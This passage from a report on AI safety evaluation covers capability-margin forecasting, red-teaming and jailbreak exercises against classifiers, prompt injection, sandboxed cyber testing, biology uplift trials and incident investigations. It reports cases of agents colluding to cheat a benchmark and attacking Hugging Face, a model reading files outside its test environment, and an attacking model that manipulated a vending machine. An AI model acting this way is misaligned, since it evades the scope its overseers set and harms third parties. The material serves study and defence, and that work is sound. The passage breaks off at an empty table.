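One objection is that the underlying model still determines most of what a system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available systems improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best abilities remain at the frontier. AISI's results partly support both sides. Extra tokens helped recent models most, so the underlying model matters a great deal, but this also means a test with a small token budget underestimates the strongest models most.

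Critics may also call these wider measures impractical or premature. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may prove unworkable, but argue that waiting until existing methods have clearly failed would leave society unprepared.

### How long an assessment lasts

Developers can also give an assessment an expiry date. Suppose that evaluators clear a model with a fourfold margin, meaning that the relevant ability would have to become four times as great to reach the threshold. If the ability doubles every *D* months, a margin of *M* lasts

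*t* = *D* × log₂ *M* months.

A fourfold margin is two doublings. If the ability doubles every four months, the margin is gone in eight months.

Researchers have estimated doubling times for time horizons, the length of task that models can complete. For cyber tasks, AISI estimates 4.7 months and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

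| Estimate | Doubling time | How long a fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| METR, mostly software tasks since 2023 | 129 days | About 8.5 months (6.8 to 10.4) |

These estimates are uncertain. Leaving any one model out of AISI's calculation changes the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the margin last between 8.2 and 10 months. But three months before AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, it had estimated eight, which would have made the margin last 16 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

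The tests are also weakest for the most capable models. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of that length. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours.

A threshold in METR's example framework shows how inaccurate such a forecast can be. A model reaches the threshold when it succeeds half the time at cyberattack challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had this success rate on tasks of about three hours, so the threshold was roughly 2.7 times as long. If task length doubled every 5.7 months, models would reach the threshold in about eight months. Yet Mythos Preview appeared only two months after Opus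 4.6 and solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Lyptus and AISI used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a developer relying on the forecast would probably have reassessed too late.

The calculation can also mislead if a developer applies it to a frozen model, because the measured trends compare successive new models. A model with fixed weights and tools does not double in ability every few months. The trends are more relevant to a product that its developer keeps updating, or to a claim about what attackers can get from the best available model.

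A frozen model's gains are more likely to come in sudden steps, as people find better ways to use it. A new tool that doubled the length of task a model could complete would use up one of the two doublings in a fourfold margin as soon as users got it. If the developer then resumed updating the system and it improved at AISI's rate, the remaining doubling would last 4.7 months.

The formula can also show whether reviews are frequent enough. At AISI's rate, ability grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a model cleared with a twofold margin could cross the threshold before its next six-month review. Measurement and reporting add further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and Anthropic's risk reports can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If results arrive a month after the six-month mark, the original margin has to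 be at least 2.8-fold to keep the model below the threshold until then.

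## Red-teaming throughout development and use

Scheduled reassessments mostly repeat existing tests, so they can miss abilities or weaknesses that nobody has written a test for. Red-teamers look for these by attacking the system and using the result of each attempt to plan the next.

The results of a single exercise before release go out of date as the system changes, but developers can keep red-teaming throughout a model's life. During training, red-teamers can attack checkpoints and the environments meant to contain them. During internal use, they can check whether the company's monitors catch a misbehaving agent, as METR did at OpenAI. After release, attackers develop new methods and the developer adds features, so safeguards that worked at launch may stop working.

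OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes ongoing work to secure an agent that reads webpages, clicks and types for its user. The agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or file that it reads. OpenAI used automated red-teaming, based on reinforcement learning, to find and patch these weaknesses after the product was in use.

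Fixed tests remain useful for comparing versions, because every version faces the same questions. But the UK government recognised in 2023 that predefined tests would probably not detect even known risks reliably enough, and suggested that developers also consider unexpected findings from exploratory work. *CART* (2026) supports this. It compared rerunning a fixed list of test cases with an automated search that varied them. The search usually found more failures, and the difference was largest where the fixed list had found almost none. A near-perfect score on a fixed list may therefore show only that the model can handle the original wording.

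### Running an exercise

Red-teamers first need to decide what they are asking and which harm they have in mind. "Can anyone break this model?" is too vague, because the answer is almost always yes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could find a universal jailbreak against classifiers that Anthropic had trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field.

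The concern was that a non-expert could make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need reliable help with many steps, so a trick that worked on only one question would be much less useful than one that worked on many. The researchers chose ten questions that testers could safely work on. The choice of questions affected the results, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and only four on the hardest.

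Next, the developer chooses the testers. Internal teams know how the model works but may share the organisation's blind spots, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Specialist firms bring expertise in areas such as biosecurity, and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, attract a wider range of people. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results do not understate the danger. Developers may need to vet these testers carefully, because the same access would help someone who wanted to misuse the model.

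The developer should also set the amount of effort in advance, in hours, attempts or money. Otherwise nobody can interpret an exercise that finds nothing. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of its cyber safeguards, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times in a session. Anthropic now runs this test eight times on each model, which makes models easier to compare.

Testers need to confirm that an attack worked before recording it as a success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Claude models, covers 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. A panel of five AI judges reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. Graders can also miss successes. In a public exercise in 2025, Anthropic found that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

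Developers and outsiders may still disagree about whether a confirmed result matters. An AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The following month, Anthropic published a draft scale for recording the severity of cyber jailbreaks in a common form. Reviewers score four things:

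- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. For example, in December 2021 a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious, but scanners now detect that flaw. The record should therefore include the date and the tools available at the time. It should also contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat the scoring, because a developer has an interest in giving its own product's weaknesses low scores.

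The developer then fixes the weakness and tests again. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws. Three days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, but that the company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

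The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. A retest should therefore include ordinary requests as well as the original attack and variations on it. Fable 5's biology safeguards had also been blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic later changed them to block far fewer.

Finally, each finding should go into the standing tests that every later version must pass. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its product, policy enforcement and classifier training. OpenAI also measured improvements in its monitoring using universal jailbreaks that AISI had found.

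As with alignment tests, the developer should keep some red-teaming findings out of training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for one comparison, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training.

### Human and automated attackers

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people can, and can repeat them whenever the model changes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Some of the difference may be because the people who automated their attacks were more skilled.

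OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. It practised against models that were learning to block its attacks, so both sides improved. To compare it with people, OpenAI's researchers took a set of scenarios containing prompt injections written by human red-teamers, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human red-teamers. *GPT-Red* (2026) cautions in a footnote that the result does not mean the model is universally better than people at red-teaming. On easy tasks, an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same supporting software made progress similar to GPT-Red's.

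A red team should report how many of a system's tools it tried as well as how many attacks succeeded, because many successes with one tool reveal little about the others. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compares three automated methods on four frontier agents. The new method, X-AgentRed, found 192 harmful scenarios, while STAC found 105 and TRACE found 27. X-AgentRed also tried about three times as many of the agents' tools as STAC and 1.8 times as many as TRACE. TRACE therefore tried more tools than STAC but found far fewer harmful scenarios.

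People still have to decide which harms matter and whether an answer would help an attacker. They can also use automated tools. Expert red-teamers outside Anthropic's bounty programme used such tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks in a system where bounty participants had found none.

### The Constitutional Classifiers exercises

For their first exercise, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively participated. The participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking the system (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and received $95,000 in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak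 to a fault in how they had deployed the system.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The researchers tested this version with automated attacks, not with the thousands of hours of human red-teaming that the prototype received. The automated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

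Anthropic also opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The exercise was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

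In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on human red-teaming of four newer classifier systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Harmless and harmful traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
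| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions.

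The reduction in computing is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the production version were as easy to break as the first system, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as easy to break as the third system, the average would be 1.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be nearly half.

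These calculations treat the attempts as independent, although red-teamers learn as they go. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments for some of the exercises. The production version may well be the most robust of the four, but one finding is not enough to establish that.

### When to stop looking

A team that keeps finding weaknesses needs some way to judge how many kinds it has missed. Suppose that red-teamers have made 200 successful attacks and sorted them into kinds, and that 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about

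12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or 6%.

This is because any one of the 200 successes could have come last, and it would have been of a new kind only if no other success was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. The estimate is rough because there are only 12 such kinds, and the true chance could plausibly be 3% or 9%.

At 6%, the team can expect to need about 17 more successes to find another kind of weakness, or about 83 hours of work if each success takes five hours. The team might stop if the remaining weaknesses are likely to be minor and the testers have more urgent work. It should continue if a single undiscovered kind could help someone cause mass casualties, because the 6% measures only how likely the next success is to reveal a new kind, not how much harm that kind could do.

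The estimate assumes that attackers keep searching in the same way. If ten chemists join a team of programmers, they may quickly find kinds of attack that the programmers would never have tried. A stronger model also breaks the assumption, because it may understand requests that confused its predecessor or use tools its predecessor could not, and so fail in new ways. A stronger automated attacker can also invent methods that earlier ones could not.

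After such a change, the team should start a new count. If six of the first 30 successes against the new model are of kinds seen only once since the change, the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is about 20%, rather than the earlier 6%. The method also needs many successes. With only one, as in the exercise on Anthropic's production classifiers, the formula gives 100%, which doesn't help the team decide when to stop.

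### Testing without causing harm

Red-teamers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, often with safeguards switched off, so an exercise can harm uninvolved people. The incidents of summer 2026 were the most serious examples. On a smaller scale, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office during a test, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. Claude Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment while an external partner was testing it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

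After the summer incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and wrote rules for resuming them. It asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and it follows them itself.

By default, a cyber evaluation must run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and testers must verify the isolation before each evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. If an evaluation needs internet access, testers must separately discuss with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope.

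Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable. If a target is offline or the task is impossible, an agent will often try another way to succeed and may leave the permitted area. The prompt has to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and someone has misconfigured the environment, the statement is false and the model may stop treating anything it sees as real. An instruction remains valid despite the error and also makes violations easier to identify.

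During the run, an automated monitor that has been given the permitted scope must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. Anthropic previously monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly plans to limit what models can do in its research systems, run regular automated security tests, extend monitoring and centralise its response to incidents.

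These rules make some tests less realistic. Testers using an isolated network cannot see everything a model would do with the open internet, which is why AISI had allowed access. Testers can build a more detailed simulation, but this takes time and the model may recognise it as fake.

### Who can stop a run or a release

An automated monitor needs to be able to stop a run, because an agent can act faster than a person can read an alert. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts someone. The person on duty should also be able to end a run without permission from the team that needs the result, and that team should not be able to restart it alone.

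The head of the red team should be able to take a serious finding directly to someone who can delay the launch and is not responsible for meeting its date. That person also needs to understand the finding. OpenAI's leaders failed to grasp the wider problem before the Hugging Face attack. A written rule about which severity levels block a release would make such mistakes less likely, because the decision would depend less on how well a tester explains the danger under pressure.

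### If the red team finds nothing

A fair objection to red-teaming is that an unsuccessful attack proves little. The public exercise in February 2025 would have looked like a success for the classifiers if it had ended after five days. Fable 5 had also gone through extensive red-teaming before Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. The zero-failure bound used for ordinary tests is little help here, because attackers choose their attempts instead of drawing them at random. They may all overlook the same weakness, and someone who finds it can then use it every time.

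How much a negative result shows also depends on how much effort went into the search. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Red-teamers testing Anthropic's whole-exchange classifier found one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours. The two exercises covered different subjects, but 74 hours is not long enough to assume that no such jailbreak exists.

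The firm never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it did in four sessions when it also used a weaker model. A red team that tests a model on its own can therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with several models.

A red team's failure to break a system is still useful evidence of how much effort an attack would take. If skilled people who know how the system works fail to break it in 1,700 hours, an amateur working for a weekend will probably fail too, unless someone publishes a method. The result is more convincing if the same team can break a version without safeguards or find a weakness that the developer planted to test the team's skill. It is much weaker evidence that the system would withstand a government with hundreds of specialists and its own automated attackers.

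Anthropic thinks making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to find and fix serious jailbreaks before malicious users find them, and is setting up a team to monitor the channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

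## Collecting new evidence quickly

Red-teamers can show that an attack works, but many decisions depend on how much a model helps people or how often it misbehaves. Measuring either well takes a study that can last most of a year, and by the time the results appear, people are using newer models.

Even fast projects publish their findings after a delay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. It came out in May, about two months after that period ended.

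Developers can shorten the delay by using quicker sources of evidence where these are strong enough, and by preparing slower sources before they need them.

### Sources ranked by speed and strength

The table runs roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate and assume that nobody has prepared in advance.

| Source | Time to a result | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Days | Weak | Experts may share a blind spot |
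| Forecasts | Days to weeks | Weak | Forecasters can misjudge both the starting point and the effect |
| New tests | Days with existing tasks, months if evaluators must write them | Strong if the model succeeds, weak if it fails | The model may reach the test's ceiling |
| Small training experiments | Weeks | Moderate | The training may not resemble a real run |
| Incident investigations | Weeks to months | Strong on what happened, weak on how often it happens | Investigators depend on the records they receive |
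| Usage data | Weeks to months after release | Moderate | People already have access, and hidden misuse goes uncounted |
| Uplift trials | Most of a year | Strong on how much a model helps people | The models are old when the results appear |

A staff survey is quick, but it may not convince a sceptic, as Anthropic found when METR reviewed its survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

New tests are quick to run when the tasks already exist. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend across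 earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Small training experiments are better than surveys or benchmark scores at identifying causes, because researchers can compare a model before and after the training, as Anthropic did with its 80 flawed environments.

Usage data can strengthen a conclusion that tests leave uncertain. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have this evidence before a public release, though a limited release can supply some of it.

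### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help novices with work that has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked by themselves on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

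All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to tell us much about whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

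The models looked more useful for growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because people dropped out after random assignment.

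Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

Participants' chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

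The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give the average novice a very large advantage in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence about the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project. Someone with more training, or with software built for laboratory work, might have gained much more from the same models.

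The results were also dated by the time they were published. The model group started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 followed four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

A trial using computer-based tasks can produce a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, novices with models scored 0.778 on average, while those without scored 0.167. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

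The two results are compatible, because a model can supply a correct answer on a screen without teaching someone to keep cells alive. Computer-based trials need no laboratory, so a developer could run one for each important model and start a laboratory trial if the results jump sharply. They cannot replace the laboratory trial, because people might fail at the practical work however good the advice is.

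### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task without a model, and researchers want to know whether a model raises this to 20%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

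where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With these success rates,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196.

The researchers therefore need about 200 people in each group, or 400 in total. With 76 in each group, about the size of the 2025 trial, they would detect the rise only about 40% of the time.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people in each group for 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups, and both sets of figures were far too high. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

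Rare outcomes need far more people:

| Success without a model | Success with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A doubling of the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% could matter a great deal if success meant a working weapon and many people were trying. Detecting that change would require training 47,000 novices, which no laboratory could do. Researchers therefore have to study a more common step and use the results to infer the risk of the rare harm.

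That reasoning can go wrong in either direction. If a project has three independent steps and a model makes success at each one 1.25 times as likely, the chance of finishing the project nearly doubles (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). But if the model helps with the easy steps and gives bad advice on the hardest one, the chance may hardly change. A trial should therefore record progress at every step, as Hong and colleagues did. This also provides more information per participant than counting only the few who finish.

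### Preparing a trial before the model exists

The laboratory sessions in the 2025 trial lasted about eight weeks, but publication took nearly six months more. If the team had released a headline result within four weeks of the last session, it would have appeared five months earlier.

The researchers registered the 2025 trial in advance and wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. A team planning for speed would need to do both, and could also agree in advance which results to release first and who will check them for dangerous details. For the 2025 trial, an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication after assessing the risks.

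Developers and research groups can do other work before they know which model they will test. An ethics board could approve a protocol that does not yet name the model. Researchers could try out the tasks on a small group to avoid basing the sample size on guesses that prove far too high. The protocol also needs a rule for models released during the study, because adding GPT-5 in August made the 2025 results harder to attribute to any one model.

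Recruitment would go faster with a standing panel of volunteers who have already passed screening and safety training. The panel would need regular replacements, because people are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory.

Shared protocols would let laboratories pool their participants. Five laboratories could each put 40 people in each group and together reach the 200 per group that one laboratory might struggle to recruit. They could combine the results only if they used the same tasks and the same definition of success. Laboratories might also reuse results from earlier internet-only groups, but recruits and search tools change over time, so each new trial would still need its own comparison group.

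### Incident investigations as evidence

Investigators can learn a lot from an incident in a few weeks, including how a model behaves in conditions that no evaluator designed a test for. One incident can establish that a model is capable of something, but not how often it would do it.

On July 29, 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Four weeks later they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It addresses seven questions:

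- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour. A regulator would probably ask those questions next.

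The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search the company's systems themselves. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

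METR concluded that agents meant to work separately had co-operated to cheat on the benchmark. They seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them, whereas earlier accounts said they were looking for the answers. The benchmark contributed to the cheating, because its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. A developer who thought the agents only wanted the answers might have protected the answers and left the impossible tasks in place.

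The extra visits improved the investigation considerably. The original plan was for two days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. METR then expanded and revised its report. If it had published after the first visit, readers would have had an account sooner, but it would have relied on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

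Even the final account has weak points. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR found no case in which the model had lied, but was not confident that its investigators would have noticed.

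OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted it, the company had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The investigators also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

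Anthropic faced the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. In its quick first report, it missed the fourth incident and said that Claude had believed the real targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later acknowledged that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the model had written, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis.

A first report can safely cover which systems a model reached and whom the company has notified. Explanations of why the model acted can come later, after experiments. Anthropic has since given METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

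### The case for publishing more evidence

In September 2026, many people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this discussion skips a step, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or refute. An auditor can check a precise claim, such as that a company monitors every training run. No company's claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control.

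Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first. She thinks investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

Companies would learn from one another. To agree on standards, they need to know what others do in enough detail to try it themselves. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details privately, so they learn mostly from public documents, which usually leave them out.

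Scientists outside the companies could help, but at present they know too little to contribute much. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from faster progress, so they might favour standards that put more weight on safety.

Publishing evidence and methods would also let people judge the evaluators, because outsiders can't tell from a verdict alone whether an investigation was thorough. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator.

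Companies object that some of this evidence is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing and training as examples. Its alternative is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning and some of the evidence. This is better than a company's unsupported word, but it only partly meets Cotra's third aim. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the October assessment of AI's effect on its research had several plausible interpretations. Outside opinions would be especially useful in such cases, but readers could not form them without seeing the evidence.

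The commercial objection can also be a safety objection, because details about how a company trains its models may help a competitor build a more dangerous one. Details that help a competitor copy a monitoring system may be harmless. Cotra's first reason is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for evidence about the pace of research.

Attackers might also use what investigators publish. That is a good reason to withhold working methods of attack, but not to withhold how many transcripts investigators read or how often a model misbehaved. Investigators can also publish some detailed evidence. Anthropic released the full transcript of its most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, so that others could build on its analysis.

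The objection about time is harder to answer because investigators need weeks to prepare evidence for publication and negotiate redactions, while a developer may have to decide within days whether to continue a training run. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down on their own initiative where safety requires it, and does not ask them to wait for publication. A company can act on private evidence now and publish it later, so that others can at least check the decision and improve the next one. She also accepts that investigators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

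### A plan for collecting evidence

A developer can prepare by writing down what evidence would change each decision and when that evidence will expire. The example below assumes the evidence is ready on January 1, 2027. The expiry date for cyber access is based on a twofold safety margin and AISI's estimate that ability doubles every 4.7 months. The other dates are judgements, and any of the listed events would make the evidence expire sooner.

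| Decision | Evidence that would change it | Quickest valid way to get it | Stale after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to relax biological safeguards | Novices gain little from the model, and the trial is large enough to exclude a gain that would matter | A computer-based trial as an early warning, then a laboratory trial prepared in advance | July 1, 2027, or the release of a model that does clearly better on the trial's tasks |
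| Whether to widen access to cyber abilities | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended software | Expert-led tests on current software, with strong elicitation | Late May 2027, or the arrival of much better tools |
| Whether to continue a training run after signs of reward hacking | The suspect environments cause misbehaviour in unrelated tasks | A small training experiment that starts from a checkpoint saved before the problem | February 1, 2027, or a major change in the training environments |
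| Whether to resume risky tests after an incident | Investigators find a cause that the repairs do not address | An outside investigation with complete records and a scope that includes the repairs | April 1, 2027, or any change of model, test environment or testing partner |
| Whether to give internal agents more freedom | Reviewers find serious misbehaviour that the monitors missed | A review of recent agent records, with planted examples to measure how much the reviewers miss | February 1, 2027, or the internal release of a more capable model |

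## Slowing, pausing and restarting training

New evidence can take weeks to arrive, and a training run can change a model a lot in that time. A developer with reason for concern must therefore decide how much work to stop while it investigates. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this decision in 2026.

### What a developer can pause

A developer can withdraw a single RL environment, stop all work on more capable models, or choose something in between. Narrow pauses disrupt little work, but they help only if the developer has correctly located the problem.

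| What stops | What it costs | What it buys | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
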